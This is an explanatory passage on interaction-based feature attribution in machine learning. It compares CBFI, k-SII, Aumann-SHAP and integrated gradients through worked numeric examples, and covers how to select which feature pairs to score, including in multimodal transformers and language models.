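For the products in the benchmark, localized CBFI gave the pair score the expected sign in at least 99 percent of cases, and k-SII did so in 97 to 98 percent. The expected sign depends on the baseline as well as the function. In the suppressor scenario, where the interaction is −5x₁x₂, a row with x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ = 0.2 has an expected score of −5 × 0.4 × (−0.3) = 0.6, which is positive even though the coefficient is negative. With a baseline of zero, the score would be −0.9.

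The same effect appears in a model of medical insurance charges. The interaction of smoking with the other inputs added an average of $7,198 to the predicted charge for smokers with a body-mass index of 30 or more, and subtracted an average of $8,804 for smokers below 30. The subtraction means that the model added less for smoking in that group than it would for a typical person in the data, not that smoking lowered anyone's predicted charge.

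Sign conventions also differ between papers. *Beyond feature attribution* (Oh, 2026) prints a pair formula that takes the drop in output from removing both inputs and subtracts the drops from removing each one alone. For x₁x₂ at (1, 1), with a baseline of zero, this gives 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, whereas the usual pair difference is +1. Yet the paper describes positive scores as synergy.

Even with the same convention, one pair score can correspond to opposite kinds of logic. Oh's August benchmark compares an OR whose two conditions are both true with an AND that has one true and one false condition. If each condition is true half the time in the background data, the pair differences are:

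- OR: 1 − 1 − 1 + 0.75 = −0.25
- AND: 0 − 0.5 − 0 + 0.25 = −0.25

In the OR, each condition makes the other unnecessary, while in the AND, the false condition prevents the true one from having any effect. To tell these two cases apart, Oh also measures what the remaining inputs do without the one in question. The second condition alone raises the OR's average output from 0.75 to 1 but lowers the AND's from 0.25 to 0.

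In fitted models, a rule that used only k-SII's single and pair scores never distinguished redundant inputs from inputs that another condition had switched off. With the extra comparison, localized CBFI correctly identified 74 percent of the redundant inputs and 76 percent of the switched-off ones. k-SII did about as well with the same comparison, so the improvement comes from the added information, not from a better estimate of the pair score.

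### Dividing a joint effect

A group's score can show how large a joint effect is, but people often want to know how much of it belongs to each input. *Aumann-SHAP* (Belahcen and Mussard, 2026) studies this for a change from one case to another, such as from a rejected loan application to an accepted one. It first separates the total change into the effects of single inputs, pairs and larger groups. It then divides each joint effect by cutting each input's change into small steps and averaging over the orders in which all the steps can occur, whereas the Shapley value divides each joint effect equally.

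When x₁x₂² moves from (0, 0) to (1, 1), changing each input in a single step gives each half the credit. With two steps per input, x₁ gets about 0.42 and x₂ gets 0.58. As the steps get smaller, the shares approach those of integrated gradients, 1/3 and 2/3. Belahcen and Mussard treat the 1/3 and 2/3 split as the ground truth and call the equal split biased. But their preferred split depends on which quantities someone chose to record, as it does with the volume of a box.

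Their heart disease example shows how much the choice can matter. They used a model trained on 13 medical measurements to compare a patient without the disease with one who had it. The patients differed in three of these measurements: cholesterol, maximum heart rate during exercise, and an electrocardiogram measurement. The part of the change in the model's output that required all three was 0.0103.

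| Input | Equal split | Aumann-SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Cholesterol | 0.0034 | −0.0044 |
| Maximum heart rate | 0.0034 | 0.0069 |
| Electrocardiogram | 0.0034 | 0.0077 |

The two-input formula 7x₁x₂ − 6x₁²x₂ produces the same reversal when both inputs move from 0 to 1. The output rises from 0 to 1, and it is zero whenever either input is zero, so the whole change is a joint effect. The equal split gives each input 0.5, but integrated gradients give −0.5 to x₁ and 1.5 to x₂.

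The negative share arises because the output rises and then falls as x₁ increases. With x₂ fixed at 1, the output peaks when x₁ is about 0.58. Increasing x₁ from there to 1 lowers the output, but removing x₁ would still bring it to zero. The equal split is based on complete removal, while integrated gradients also count how the output changes in between.

Belahcen and Mussard describe the positive share for cholesterol as a sign error that could misdirect treatment. The example doesn't establish this, because nobody knows a correct split for these patients. The proof that Aumann-SHAP approaches integrated gradients also requires a smooth function, and this model is made of decision trees, whose output changes in jumps. Most importantly, the negative number covers only the part of the effect that needs all three changes. Cholesterol also has effects alone and in pairs, so its total contribution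 could still be positive.

The two rules usually rank the inputs the same way. Their rankings differed in 17 of 138 changes from a low to a high credit score (12.3 percent), and those changes tended to have large joint effects.

### Finding the pairs worth scoring

The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of inputs. Eight inputs form 28 pairs, while the 458 grid points in the sea surface temperature benchmark form 104,653 pairs and almost 16 million triples. Selbæk and Hammer point out that most pair terms are close to zero, so an explanation that includes pairs needs a way to choose which ones to keep.

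One solution is to select promising inputs first and score only the pairs among them. Kim, Babiker and colleagues (2026) do this for models that combine text with images in *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers*. They look for words and parts of an image that work together, for example in predicting a film's genre from its poster and plot. With 200 words and 200 image patches, there would be 40,000 such pairs. Keeping only the highest-scoring tenth of the words and of the patches would leave 400 pairs.

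Kim and colleagues select the words and patches using a score that combines the model's attention weights with gradients. They then estimate the Shapley interaction index for the remaining pairs by restoring random sets of inputs and calculating the pair difference each time. Their printed formula has 2 × n! in the denominator instead of (n − 1)!, but this doesn't affect their estimates, which are averages of the sampled differences.

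Selecting inputs by their individual scores can discard the ones that interact. Selecting by gradient would drop a word and an image patch that each suffice for the prediction, because both gradients are zero for a true OR. Selecting by integrated gradients would drop both inputs to the smooth XOR at (1, 1). Selection also compounds errors, because a pair is kept only if both of its inputs are. If each relevant input independently has an 80 percent chance of being kept, the pair has a 64 percent chance.

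This is a particular concern for Kim and colleagues because they also look for redundant pairs, in which either input can replace the other. They found that masking the highest-ranked pairs harmed predictions more than masking the same number of random pairs. This is good evidence that the selected pairs matter, but the test would miss any important pair that the selection had already removed.

Oh selects inputs by a score designed for interactions. The score is an input's effect when all the others have their actual values, minus its effect when all the others come from a background row. With a background of zeros, the score is −1 for each input to the OR and −2 for each input to the XOR, so Oh would select both inputs in both cases. The number of model runs grows only linearly with the number of inputs.

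In a test with five interacting pairs among 10 to 200 inputs, the twelve inputs that this selection kept always included all ten relevant ones. With 50 inputs, the selection reduced the time per row from 41 seconds to 4 without lowering the share of correct pairs. With 200 inputs, the method found 61 percent of the pairs, compared with 74 percent for TreeSHAP. Since the selection had kept every relevant input, the method must have missed the other pairs when it scored them afterwards. Keeping twelve inputs also suited a test with ten relevant ones, but in real data the number of relevant inputs is unknown.

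Language models make the search harder, since a prompt can easily contain a thousand tokens. Oh mentions *ProxySPEX* (2025) as a method that scales up the search by looking for sparse interactions, assuming that only a few of the possible combinations matter. SPEX, from which it takes its name, uses the same general approach.

This assumption can greatly reduce the number of runs. Suppose a model has 1,024 inputs, all equal to 1, and its output is the product of two of them, but we don't know which two. Testing every pair would take 523,776 runs. Instead, we can set all the inputs to a baseline of zero and restore the first 512. If the output is 1, both factors are in the first half, and if it is 0, at least one is in the second half. We halve the remaining range each time and find the later of the two factors in 10 runs. We then keep that factor in place and find the other the same way,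 for a total of about 20 runs.

This works because the output changes only once both factors are present. In a real language model, many tokens each change the output a little, so a single run doesn't give a clear yes or no. A practical method must estimate many effects from noisy differences, and it can miss important combinations if there are more of them than it assumes.
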